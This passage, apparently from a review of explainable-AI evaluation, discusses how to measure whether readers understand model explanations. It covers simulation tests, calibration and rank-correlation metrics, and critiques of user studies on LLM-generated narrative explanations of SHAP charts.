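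In counterfactual simulation, people see a case, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output after a change to the case. In one example from Hase and Bansal, the model rated a film review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive. Participants had to predict whether the rating would change for a version that began "A teary film" and had two other changes. The rating did change. One explanation method gave only the word "bittersweet" as the reason for the positive rating. This didn't help, because knowing that a word was enough for a positive rating doesn't tell you what happens without it. After participants had seen explanations from the various methods, only 7 of 13 answers were right.

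The narrative about the loan applicant has the same gap. It reports that her age counted in her favour but not whether the model would have rejected her at 45.

A high score on either kind of simulation shows that readers can predict the model's outputs on cases like those in the test, but not that they know why the model produces them. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, discusses two shortcuts to a high score. Readers can often predict the output for a new case from similar cases with known outputs. Also, if the model is usually right, an explanation that helps readers find the right answer will help them predict the model's output, even if it contains no information about the model's internals. To limit the first shortcut, *ALMANACS* uses test cases that differ systematically from the explained ones.

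Some researchers save money by having language models make the predictions instead of people. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), these simulators can make predictions without using the explanations, in which case a good score is weak evidence that the explanations are good.

### The base-rate trap

People can score well at predicting a model's outputs just by learning which output is most common. If a loan model approves 80% of applicants, someone who always guesses "approve" is right 80% of the time without reading the explanation. A reader who correctly predicts 75% of the approvals and 75% of the rejections gets a lower score, 75%, even though she can partly tell the two apart.

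One remedy is to average the accuracy on the two outputs:

balanced accuracy = (share of approvals predicted correctly + share of rejections predicted correctly) / 2

The guesser now gets (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, while the reader still gets 75%. A test with equal numbers of approvals and rejections has the same effect.

A similar problem arises when the model is usually right. One of Hase and Bansal's models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with 83% accuracy. A participant who always gave the true answer would have correctly predicted this model's output 83% of the time without knowing anything about the model. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test cases so that the model was right half the time for each output, and checked that participants knew this. In the counterfactual tests, each change to the input had a 50% chance of leaving the output the same.

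The disadvantage of balancing is that the test no longer resembles normal use. If a reader scores 60% on cases where the model is wrong half the time, we can't infer how often the same reader would correctly predict the model's output when a bank uses it.

### Accounts in the reader's own words

Researchers can also ask people to describe their mental models directly. Hoffman and colleagues list several ways to do this, including thinking aloud during a task, drawing a diagram and finding the mistakes in a faulty explanation. To score an account, researchers can divide it into statements and compare them with an expert's. In Hoffman and colleagues' cruise-control example, the expert's explanation contains six statements, and the share of these that a user's account includes indicates how complete it is.

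Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, distinguish this completeness ("the whole truth") from soundness ("nothing but the truth"). They apply the terms to explanations, but one can score a mental model in the same way:

soundness = true statements / all statements the reader makes

completeness = true statements / all statements in a full and correct account

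Kulesza and colleagues measured understanding with a single score. They played recommended songs to 17 people with no background in computer science, and after each song asked why the system had chosen it. They counted the correct and incorrect statements in each person's responses, including answers to a final questionnaire, then subtracted the incorrect from the correct and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

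A single score can hide important differences between readers. Suppose a full account has 20 statements. One reader makes 12 true statements and 6 false ones, and another makes 6 true statements and no false ones. Subtracting false statements from true ones gives both readers a score of 6 before conversion. The first reader's account is 60% complete and 67% sound, while the second's is 30% complete and 100% sound. The first reader knows more about the model but could also mislead people who ask her about it.

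People who describe the model correctly may just be repeating the explanation. Kulesza's participants, for example, had their explanation on paper during the session. Some people also know more than they can put into words. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well although their understanding of it was limited or even wrong, and another in which better diagrams weren't associated with better predictions. They recommend using more than one method and asking people to give a reason and a confidence rating with each prediction.

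### Decision tasks

In a decision task, people make a choice with the model's help, and researchers measure how good the choice is. This measure is the closest to what explanations are for. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) reports that Buçinca and colleagues recommend measuring how well the person and the model perform together, because neither self-ratings nor tests of mental models predict that performance well.

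However, people can perform well without understanding the model. If it is right 80% of the time, someone who follows it blindly is also right 80% of the time. To do better, they have to recognise its mistakes. Suppose there are two options, and someone follows the model in 90% of the cases where it is right and 50% of those where it is wrong. In 100 cases, they make 72 correct choices by following it and 10 by overruling it, or 82 in total.

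A reader can catch half of the model's mistakes and still score only two points higher than if she had trusted it blindly. Researchers should therefore report reliance (how often people follow the model) separately for the model's right and wrong predictions. A low score doesn't prove a lack of understanding, since people may correctly suspect a mistake without knowing what to choose instead.

### Putting a number on the gap

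There are three useful ways to measure how far a reader's idea of the model is from the model itself. The simplest uses prediction accuracy:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Ideally, the baseline comes from a comparable group that saw the same cases and predictions but no explanation. Hase and Bansal instead compared the same people before and after. Their largest gain for either type of data came from LIME, a feature-attribution method, on the income data. It was 11 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 20 points, from an average of 71% beforehand. All their participants had taken a computer science or statistics course, so non-experts might gain less.

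Another measure compares the features that readers think matter with those that have the largest scores. If both lists rank n features without ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. It is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order. The SHAP scores for the loan applicant rank the credit amount first, age second, housing third and the purpose of the loan fourth (leaving out sex, which ties with purpose). If a reader puts housing first, then the credit amount, age and purpose, the squared differences are 4, 1, 1 and 0. The correlation is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

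With only four features, a random order has a one-in-six chance of a correlation of 0.8 or more, so researchers need many readers or longer lists. The measure also does not capture the direction of a feature's effect, so a reader with the perfect order could still wrongly believe that the applicant's youth counted against her. It cannot detect errors in the SHAP scores themselves either.

The last measure compares how well readers think they can predict the model with how well they do:

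overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy

Researchers measure overconfidence by asking readers for the probability that each of their predictions is right. A reader who is 80% confident on average and right 60% of the time is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

This invented experiment uses all three. Two groups of 100 people study the same ten loan applicants and the model's decisions, and one group also reads a narrative about each. Both groups then predict the model's decisions on 20 new applicants, half of whom the model approves.

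| | No explanation | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Rank correlation with the SHAP scores | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Correct predictions out of 20 | 12.4 (62%) | 12.2 (61%) |
| Average confidence in predictions | 66% | 81% |

With the narratives, readers' accuracy fell by 1 point, which is effectively no change, while their overconfidence rose from 4 points to 20. The rank correlation improved because people remembered which features the narratives emphasised, but they didn't learn how the features combine, such as how large a loan has to be before it outweighs a favourable age. The narratives could be worse than no explanation, because they made people more sure of predictions that were no better. Researchers who only asked for self-ratings would conclude that the narratives worked.

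### What readers infer about a model's confidence

Readers may also use an explanation to judge whether the model's answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States. The explanations were the models' own justifications of their answers, not texts based on feature scores or activations. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

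Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which participants couldn't see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. For trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

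They used two measures. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose someone gives ten answers a 90% chance of being right, and six are right. They give another ten a 60% chance, and five are right. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the answers, or 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20. Excessive confidence in one group can't cancel out excessive doubt in another, as it can in a simple measure of overconfidence.

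The other measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore had useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their ordinary explanations conveyed little of it. Readers were also much worse calibrated than the models, mostly because they trusted the answers too much. Part of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions, because Steyvers and colleagues included many that the models were unsure about. The models got only 50% to 63% right, and readers might reasonably have expected better. The choice of questions doesn't explain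 why readers were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the models' explanations and whether they included the phrase "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Readers responded sensibly to these phrases, but they also trusted longer explanations more. The extra text didn't help them identify the correct answers, as their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a statement of confidence.

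The researchers then selected the ratings from cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is promising, but an experiment that matched the wording from the start would be more convincing.

Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's response. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't improve their choices, because people who correctly doubted an answer usually didn't know a better one.

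## Surveys of preference and self-rated understanding

Several research groups have shown people either a chart with and without generated text or two texts about the same evidence. They then asked people which version they preferred and how well they felt they understood the model.

### Three small surveys

In *LLMs for XAI*, an early step towards Explingo, Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024) recruited 20 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants looked at six predictions, three about house prices and three about students' performance. Each came with a bar chart and a short text that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written from the three largest SHAP scores.

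Twelve people preferred the narratives overall, four preferred the charts and the other four had no preference. If the 16 people with a preference had each tossed a coin, they would have split at least this unevenly about 8% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. The participants also rated their agreement with five statements from 1 to 5:

| Subject of the statement | Narrative | Chart |
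|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the algorithm works | 4.44 | 4.07 |
| Usefulness | 4.54 | 4.07 |
| Knowing when to trust the algorithm | 3.86 | 3.09 |
| Clarity | 4.55 | 3.57 |
| Enough detail | 4.17 | 2.99 |

The narratives scored higher on every statement, with the smallest lead on understanding how the algorithm works and the largest on detail. Part of the lead on detail may be because the language models also received each feature's average value, so they could mention, for example, that a house had an unusually large second floor.

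The result on trust is odd because SHAP scores show how each feature moved a prediction but not whether the prediction is right. It isn't clear how either format could have helped people know when to trust the algorithm.

The texts were also better than those a typical user would get. Zytek and colleagues generated 180 narratives, rated them and picked the best for the study. On their correctness scale of 0 to 2, GPT-4's narratives averaged 1.79 and GPT-3.5's averaged 1.21.

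A chart may simply need some text beside it, in which case almost any text would help. Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, therefore compared two kinds. Their model predicts liver disease from blood tests, and they explained it in three ways:

1. SHAP charts alone.
2. The charts with a text that ChatGPT wrote when they simply asked it to explain the chart.
3. The charts with a text from a fuller prompt, which described the features, the model's purpose and the symbols in the chart, and asked for everyday language.

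Five laypeople and two doctors rated how understandable each version was, again from 1 to 5:

| Readers | Charts alone | With simple text | With fuller text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople (5) | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Doctors (2) | 3.25 | 3.90 | 4.20 |

The laypeople's ratings rose most, but even with the fuller text they only about matched the doctors' ratings of the charts alone. The doctors said they wanted shorter texts. With so few people, one layperson raising a rating by one point moves that statement's average by 0.2. Dwiyanti and colleagues don't report the order in which people saw the three versions, so some of the rise could come from growing familiarity with the charts. They describe the experiment as preliminary.

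A text can also get good ratings even if parts of it don't come from the model. One of the fuller texts described a patient's high liver enzyme level as "possibly due to alcohol use". That cause isn't in the SHAP scores, but a reader might well find the text clearer because of it.

Pourghasem (2025), in *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, also asked people to judge the accuracy of the texts. The model being explained recognises activities such as walking and sitting from motion sensors. Nine non-experts and three people familiar with explainable AI each compared 12 pairs of texts, one from a template and one from a language model. They preferred the language model's text in 77.8% of responses.

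The non-experts also rated the language model's texts as more faithful than the templates, although those texts could not have been more accurate, because the templates matched the attribution scores by design. With earlier prompts, the model had sometimes described an attribution score as a sensor reading. One text claimed that the person had accelerated strongly upwards, when the score only showed that the sensor mattered to the prediction. Pourghasem added an instruction to prevent such errors before the survey, so the final texts may have been as accurate as the templates. Pourghasem suggests that people rated the templates as less faithful because they were less clear.

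The three experts' ratings of faithfulness didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of text. Three people are too few to show that experts judge accuracy any better.

### Seven charts, with and without text

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, ran a larger and more careful experiment. They preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 128 people through Prolific in August 2026. Each person rated seven charts twice, once without text and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Half saw all seven charts without text first, and the other half started with the text versions.

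Four of the charts each explain a single prediction: a person's job, a patient's risk of a heart attack, another patient's risk of death, and a defect in a circuit board. The other three show how a model behaves overall when it predicts credit risk, demand for rental bikes or the quality of manufactured goods. The charts include highlighted words, SHAP scores and a heatmap.

GPT-5.6 Sol received a picture of each chart, some background on the model, and a prompt for a six-part explanation: what the AI does, the type of chart, how to read it, what it shows in this case, an example or analogy, and the practical implications. According to the circuit board explanation, yellow marks the areas that influenced the model most, and the bright area is a connector on the left, where the inspector should look for a missing or faulty component. The explanation also includes a warning that the heatmap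 doesn't show why the anomaly occurred.

This is more like a guide to the chart than a narrative explanation, since it doesn't connect the evidence into a story about how the model reached its output. The experiment therefore tests whether adding text helps, not whether a story works better than a list. Even comparing a story with a list might not settle the second question because, as *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026) notes, stories often change the order of events, the amount of context and the emphasis all at once.

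After each chart, participants rated two statements from 1 to 5. One was "I understand how the model works", and the other was about trust in the model's prediction.

| | Chart alone | Chart with text | Estimated gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 (0.27 to 0.43) |
| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 (0.18 to 0.33) |

Ratings of understanding and trust rose for all seven charts, although the rise in trust for the job prediction was not statistically significant. Allowing the effect to differ between people widens the intervals to 0.22 to 0.48 for understanding and 0.14 to 0.37 for trust, but both still exclude zero.

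The text made a large difference to how some participants rated their understanding and little or no difference to how most others did. With the text, 55% gave higher average ratings, 19% gave the same and 26% gave lower ones. The median change was 0.14 points, equivalent to raising one of the seven ratings by a single point.

Truss and colleagues had run the same experiment in October 2025 with 63 other people, using texts from the older GPT-4o. Perceived understanding rose by 0.43 points and perceived trust by 0.30. The similar result makes a fluke unlikely. There is also no sign that a newer language model produces larger gains, though comparing two separate samples is weak evidence on that point.

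### Did people trust the model because they understood it?

Truss and colleagues expected the text to increase trust by increasing understanding. To examine this, they split the average gain in trust into two parts:

gain in trust = a × b + c′

Here a is the average gain in perceived understanding, b is the additional gain in trust that went with each extra point of perceived understanding, and c′ is the remaining gain in trust. Using the reported figures, the total gain in trust is 0.351 × 0.682 + 0.016 = 0.255 points. Nearly all of it, 0.239 points (95% interval 0.115 to 0.380), went with a gain in perceived understanding.

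People who raised their rating of understanding also tended to raise their rating of trust, but this doesn't show that understanding caused the trust. Participants gave both ratings straight after looking at the same material, so anyone who just liked the text might have raised both. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis can't establish the cause, and that the text may have produced only an illusion of understanding, like the one Chromik and colleagues found in people who used SHAP scores.

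The evidence for a gain in trust is also weaker than the evidence for a gain in understanding. People who see the same chart with and without text can guess which version the researchers hope will do better. Using only each person's first seven ratings reduces this problem, because it compares 64 people who saw the text with 64 who didn't. In this comparison, perceived understanding was again 0.35 points higher with the text, but perceived trust was only 0.10 points higher, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.32.

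Truss and colleagues reply that this comparison discards half the data, and that their main estimate of 0.26 lies well inside the interval. That's fair, and the smaller figure doesn't refute the larger one. But the gain in understanding is the only result that both comparisons support.

### Who gained most?

Ratings of understanding and trust rose more among people who rarely used explainable-AI tools. For each step down the scale of how often people used them, the gain was about 0.16 points larger for understanding and about 0.13 points larger for trust. This is encouraging because the texts are meant to help non-experts.

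However, there are less encouraging explanations. Someone who already gives charts a 4 or 5 has little room to go higher, so we expect larger gains among people who start lower. Truss and colleagues also mention that inexperienced readers may have been overconfident after reading the text.

The sample didn't include many newcomers to explainable AI either. About 59% of participants said they used explainable-AI tools at least weekly, and only 19% (24 people) reported little or no use. The 59% figure seems too high for members of the public, and some participants may have counted ordinary chatbots. Truss and colleagues say we can't treat the sample as new to explainable AI. Participants were also highly educated, since 89% had a bachelor's or master's degree as their highest qualification.

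By contrast, the text increased trust more among people who used AI more often and people with more education. Those with at least a master's degree gained 0.42 points of trust, compared with 0.16 for everyone else, but their gain in understanding was not significantly larger. These analyses were exploratory, so another study needs to confirm the differences. If they are real, they count against the idea that the text increases trust mainly by helping people who understand the least.

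### What people were rating

Truss and colleagues measured understanding with one statement. Shymanski averaged responses to three statements for each quality, so the results depend less on how people interpret any one statement.

The bigger problem is that "I understand how the model works" doesn't fit charts that explain only one prediction, such as the SHAP scores for one patient. Participants who took the statement literally should have rated those charts lower. Yet the highest average rating, 4.26, went to highlighted words in one person's biography, and the lowest, 3.32, went to a plot of SHAP scores across a whole manufacturing dataset. The text also raised ratings by similar amounts, 0.36 points for charts about single predictions and 0.32 for charts about overall behaviour. People seem to have rated how easy the material was to follow rather than how much they knew about the model.

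This may also explain why the text helped most with two of the hardest charts. The heatmap of the circuit board started at 3.37 and gained 0.53, and the manufacturing plot started at 3.11 and gained 0.41. A sentence explaining the colours could make either chart feel much easier, which would be a real benefit, but a good legend might do the same.

### How much of the text did they read?

Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all three attention checks, and 41 failed one that asked whether 2010 came after 1990. Truss and colleagues suspect that this question may have had a faulty answer key, because 27 of those 41 people passed both of the other checks. The gains were slightly larger among the 75 who passed all three, at 0.38 for understanding and 0.28 for trust, so the result doesn't depend on people who failed the checks.

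The time people spent on each page is more worrying. The text about the circuit board has about 200 words, which most adults would need at least 40 seconds to read. The median participant spent 14.8 seconds on that page, including looking at the picture and giving both ratings, slightly less than the 16.0 seconds for the picture alone. Most participants can't have read the whole text, yet it produced the largest gain in perceived understanding of all seven.

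Across all the charts, the median time was 22.7 seconds with text and 21.4 without. In the earlier experiment with GPT-4o, it rose from 21.4 to 41.1 seconds, so those participants probably read much more. Truss and colleagues report this difference but do not explain it. Skimming may still have helped participants, for example by teaching them that yellow means important. But a tidy, expert-looking text may also make people feel better informed before they have read much of it.

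To help distinguish these possibilities, researchers could give another group a text of the same length and style as the explanation that either doesn't explain the chart or explains a different case. The people who saw only a chart got a short description of the task, the data and the type of chart, but nothing comparable to the six-part explanation.

In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants judged the size of a model's error from its features, SHAP scores and performance figures. Some also received a narrative about the case, while others received a narrative about a different case as a control.

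| Text | Average confidence | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.81 | 45.0% |
| Narrative about this case | 3.95 | 47.9% |
| Narrative about another case | 3.90 | 45.8% |

The narrative about the wrong case raised confidence nearly as much as the one about the right case, though the wrong-case narrative's effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Neither narrative significantly improved people's judgements. This doesn't show that the same thing happened with Truss and colleagues' charts, but a comparison with no text can't rule it out.

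The format of an explanation may not matter much. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people received an AI's recommendations for cooking an egg, with explanations in one of three formats. Having an explanation raised their perceived understanding of both the recommendation and the egg-cooking machine. If any reasonable explanation has this effect, we can't learn much about generated text from its higher ratings.

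### Reasons to trust that explain nothing

GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt also included instructions to explain how the chart helps real users and to include "any relevant accuracy improvements" from the original studies. The text about the circuit board therefore ends by reporting that such heatmaps raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This is a good reason to trust the heatmaps, but it doesn't explain what the inspection model did with this board.

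Truss and colleagues checked whether such claims could account for their results. Three of the seven texts contained performance information, two favourable and one unfavourable. Without the two favourable texts, the gains were still 0.31 for understanding and 0.21 for trust, so the accuracy figures explain only a small part of the effect at most. However, the instruction to describe practical benefits applied to every chart, so excluding some texts doesn't remove its influence.

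Participants' comments are inconclusive. At the end of the study, Truss and colleagues asked whether the explanations had changed people's understanding of the model or their trust in it. They counted keywords and found words related to understanding or clarity in 66% of the answers. But the question itself used the word "understanding", and the count included answers from people who said they did not understand.

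Ratings of how helpful the texts were are more informative. People who found the texts more helpful gave higher ratings of understanding overall, but they didn't gain more from the text than others did (the correlation between helpfulness rating and gain was −0.01). This suggests that helpfulness ratings partly reflect how generously people rate in general.

### What opinions can and can't establish

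People seem to like these texts. Readers preferred the language model's prose in both surveys that asked for a preference, and Martens and colleagues also got favourable reactions to XAIstories. This matters because an explanation that people find unpleasant to read won't help them, however accurate it is. Truss and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that adding text to an unfamiliar chart makes people feel they understand more.

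Researchers sometimes ask for opinions on things they could measure. *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning* (2026) describes a survey in which non-experts compared data stories with SHAP plots, using two questionnaires with 200 respondents each. Among other qualities, they rated how well an explanation aids long-term memory, which they could only guess at. Researchers could measure this by asking the same people a week later what they remember.

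The same problem applies to understanding. Truss and colleagues recommend that future studies add comprehension questions, error-finding tasks, and measures of whether people follow the model's advice. After the chart about one patient's risk of death, they could easily have asked a comprehension question, such as whether the patient's blood pressure raised or lowered the prediction, and compared the answers with and without the text.

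## Experiments that score comprehension

Few researchers have given people a generated explanation and then asked them questions with known right answers. Martens and colleagues did so in the last of their four studies of XAIstories. The other three were opinion surveys, so we can compare what people thought of the stories with what they learned from them.

### How convincing people found XAIstories

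In the first survey, 82 users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, looked at six photographs that a classifier had mislabelled. They wrote a short explanation of each mistake and then compared it with one from GPT-4. In 75.4% of cases, they found GPT-4's explanation at least as convincing as their own. On average, they spent 68 seconds writing an explanation and 5 seconds judging GPT-4's.

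In a baseline version, Martens and colleagues left the counterfactual explanation out of the prompt, so GPT-4 had to guess which part of the picture had misled the classifier. Even so, people found the resulting stories at least as convincing as their own in 66.8% of cases.

The second survey covered stories about predictions from tabular data. The 66 participants read two stories each and judged them convincing in 93.2% of cases. They saw the features, so they could check a story's statements about the person, but they could not check its statements about the model because they did not see the SHAP scores.

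In the third survey, 36 data scientists saw the SHAP scores as well and found the stories convincing in 77.8% of cases. They may have been harder to convince because they could check the stories against the scores, or just because they had more training. Only 38.9% agreed that the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, but 91.7% expected the stories to do this for a general audience.

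### Did the XAIstories test measure knowledge of the model?

For the scored test, 68 non-experts played bank employees reviewing a model's credit ratings. They answered each of four kinds of question twice, once with a story and once with a chart of the SHAP scores. Each of the eight questions was about a different applicant.

| Question | Correct with story | Correct with chart | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
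| 1. Which one-sentence summary best describes why this person got this rating? | 83.8% | 33.8% | 50.0 points |
| 2. How would a change in two of the features be likely to affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% | 16.2 points |
| 3. Which statement corresponds to the story or chart? | 67.6% | 61.7% | 5.9 points |
| 4. What credit decision would you make? (scored as agreement with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% | 0 points |

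These percentages imply 95% intervals of roughly 36 to 64 points for the first difference, 0 to 33 for the second and −10 to 22 for the third. The second result is weaker than its reported p-value of 0.029 suggests, because that value comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only an advantage for the stories. A two-sided test gives about 0.06.

The large gain on question 1 probably came from the summary that the prompt told GPT-4 to put at the end of every story. People with a story could compare that summary with the answer options, while people with a chart had to work one out themselves. A summary helps anyone who wants the gist of a decision, but the gain mostly reflects whether people understood the text. Question 3 is explicitly about the text or chart, and there the stories had no clear advantage.

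Question 2, a form of counterfactual simulation, best tests knowledge of the model because it asks about a change that the explanation doesn't describe. But someone could often answer it from everyday knowledge, for example that more savings make a borrower safer. Nobody answered the questions without seeing an explanation, so we can't tell how many people would have got them right anyway.

For the fourth question, participants had to imagine that their bank accepts only clients with above-average creditworthiness. This question has no right answer, so Martens and colleagues counted how often participants' decisions matched the model's. The stories made no difference to how often they matched.

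The applicants also differed, so some of the gap on any question could come from one applicant's case being easier than another's. And SHAP charts are unfamiliar to non-experts, so a plain list of the same scores in words might have done as well as a story. The test supports using text with non-experts, but not narrative text in particular.

Participants also misjudged which format was faster. Although 72.1% favoured the stories for speed, participants took 10.6% longer to answer with a story than with a chart. Martens and colleagues argue that the extra time was worthwhile because people who spent longer on a story answered more accurately. They estimate that each additional minute was associated with about 3.6% more correct answers. The estimate for charts was 3.7%, but it wasn't statistically significant. The two estimates are too close to conclude that extra time helps with stories but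 not with charts.

### The same facts as a list and as a story

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared two texts instead of a text and a chart. Their system, CoNS-Explorer, explains causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effects. It records the facts in a graph, then generates either a direct text or a story from the same record. The direct text describes the variables and their relationships. The story presents those relationships as a sequence of events involving a fictional character with a goal. A program and human reviewers check both texts against the record.

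The two texts were also close in length, with the story less than 10% longer in all four pairs. A gain from the story would therefore be hard to attribute to extra facts or much more text.

The graphs were teaching material that had been reviewed, not the internals of a trained model. One was about private tutoring and test scores, and the other about interest rates and inflation. Because the graphs were correct by definition, the experiment tests only how well readers understand an accurate text, not whether a text is faithful to a model.

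The 240 participants all saw the same graphs and numbers. Half got the direct text and half got the story. They had to understand correlations and the basic meaning of "controlling for a variable", so they weren't complete beginners in statistics. Each answered six multiple-choice questions, two of each of these kinds:

- **Confounding.** Pupils with more tutoring have lower scores overall, but higher scores than other pupils who started at the same level. The participant has to see that the starting level affects both tutoring and the final score.
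- **Outcome selection.** If we look only at the pupils with the highest final scores, two causes of a high score can appear related even when they aren't.
- **Total-effect adjustment.** Tutoring changes how much pupils study by themselves, which in turn affects their scores. Comparing only pupils who study equally hard removes that part of tutoring's effect.

The questions were too easy. People got 87.9% right with the direct text and 91.5% with the story, and 76.7% of participants got all six right.

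| Analysis | Story compared with direct text | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed model (primary) | Odds ratio 1.55 | 95% interval 0.34 to 7.10 |
| Accuracy predicted by the mixed model | 1.16 points higher | 95% interval −0.48 to 3.25 |
| Average score | 5.49 versus 5.28 out of 6 | p = 0.21 |
| Population average (secondary) | Odds ratio 1.89 | 95% interval 1.02 to 3.48 |

### Why the two analyses disagree

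With the direct text, people gave about 7.3 right answers for each wrong one (87.9 / 12.1), and with the story they gave about 10.8 (91.5 / 8.5). Dividing the second of these odds by the first gives an odds ratio of about 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean the story made no difference.

The primary analysis estimates how much the story would change the odds for one person:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × story + γ + u

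where p is the probability of a right answer, "story" is 1 for people who read the story and 0 for the others, γ adjusts for the difficulty of the question, and u is the person's own ability. The odds ratio is e^β₁.

This model separates the effect of the text from readers' abilities using six answers per person. Most people got all six right. A perfect score could come from someone fairly good at these questions or extremely good, so it contains little information about u. The estimate of β₁ is therefore imprecise, with an interval that ranges from the story cutting the odds by two thirds to multiplying them by seven.

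The secondary analysis compares the average odds in the two groups without estimating anyone's ability. It allows for the fact that six answers from one person aren't independent. This comparison is easier to make with these data, so the interval is narrower.

The two methods would give different odds ratios even with perfect data. Suppose half the readers would get 50% of questions right with the direct text and the other half would get 98%, and the story doubles each reader's odds of answering correctly. The first half would rise to 66.7% and the second to 99.0%. Average accuracy would rise from 74% to 82.8%, so the odds ratio for the whole group would be only 1.7, although it is 2 for each reader.

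The group ratio should therefore normally be closer to 1 than the individual ratio, but in this experiment it was further away (1.89 compared with 1.55). This suggests that at least one estimate is unreliable, so we shouldn't conclude that the story helped people on average but not individually.

The secondary result deserves little weight. Its interval only just excludes 1, and in the simplest comparison, average scores did not differ significantly. Deng and colleagues describe it as a check that doesn't replace the primary analysis. The mixed model's estimate in percentage points is more useful than either odds ratio, and it suggests that any overall gain on these questions was small, though harder questions would have left more room for one.

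### Where the story helped

Most of the gain came from the two questions about total-effect adjustment. In the secondary analysis, people who read the story scored 9.1 points higher on them (95% interval 3.1 to 15.1). Because these were two of the six questions, they account for about 3 points of the 3.6-point difference in overall accuracy between the groups.

A plausible reason is that these questions require people to follow a chain from tutoring to independent study to test scores, and to notice that holding independent study fixed blocks part of tutoring's effect. A story presents that chain as one event leading to another. The other two kinds of question depend on a shared cause or on how someone selected the data, which fit less naturally into a sequence.

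But this was an exploratory analysis of two questions. In the mixed model, the story's advantage on them was large but not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (odds ratio 6.82, p = 0.17). Deng and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with more questions of this kind.

The story had a clearer effect on how the task felt. On a 7-point scale, people's sense of being present in the situation averaged 5.77 with the story and 5.22 with the direct text. Their ratings of trust and mental effort barely differed. If a story makes people feel present without making them much more accurate, engagement ratings won't show whether they understood it.

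### What people read when they can choose

In a second study, Deng and colleagues gave 24 other people the graph, the direct text and the story together. These participants had at most introductory knowledge of causal inference, statistics or data analysis. They worked through six tasks about rice farming, tutoring and supply chains, changed values in the graph, and opened whichever text they wanted. The researchers then interviewed them.

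All 24 participants relied on the graph or its numbers to work out what was connected to what. Twenty used the direct text to check details, such as whether an arrow meant an increase or a decrease. The story was most useful for unfamiliar subjects. One participant didn't understand why a larger leaf area would make rice stalks more likely to fall over until reading the story. The same person complained that "the story context is too strong" and that it brought in unnecessary information.

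Seven participants found the characters or plot distracting, and 22 mentioned problems with length, repetition or terminology. When the interviewers asked about an ideal explanation, 21 preferred a layered or on-demand one, such as a short conclusion with details available if they got stuck.

The study reports that 23 out of 24 people found the story useful, but that count includes people who only acknowledged that a story could be valuable, so it is less impressive than it looks. The study also doesn't report how many tasks people got right. It does provide evidence about what people look for in each format, and it suggests that a narrative works better alongside a graph and a plain text than in place of them.

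### Finding the biggest number without knowing what it means

A reader can pick out the most important feature in an explanation and still misunderstand that feature's score. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with QCancer, a model that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students.

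Everyone saw SHAP scores in a chart. They also saw scores from a simpler method, Occlusion-1, which half of them got as a chart and half as text. Occlusion-1 changes one feature to a healthy baseline value and leaves the others alone:

score = f(x) − f(x with that feature at its baseline)

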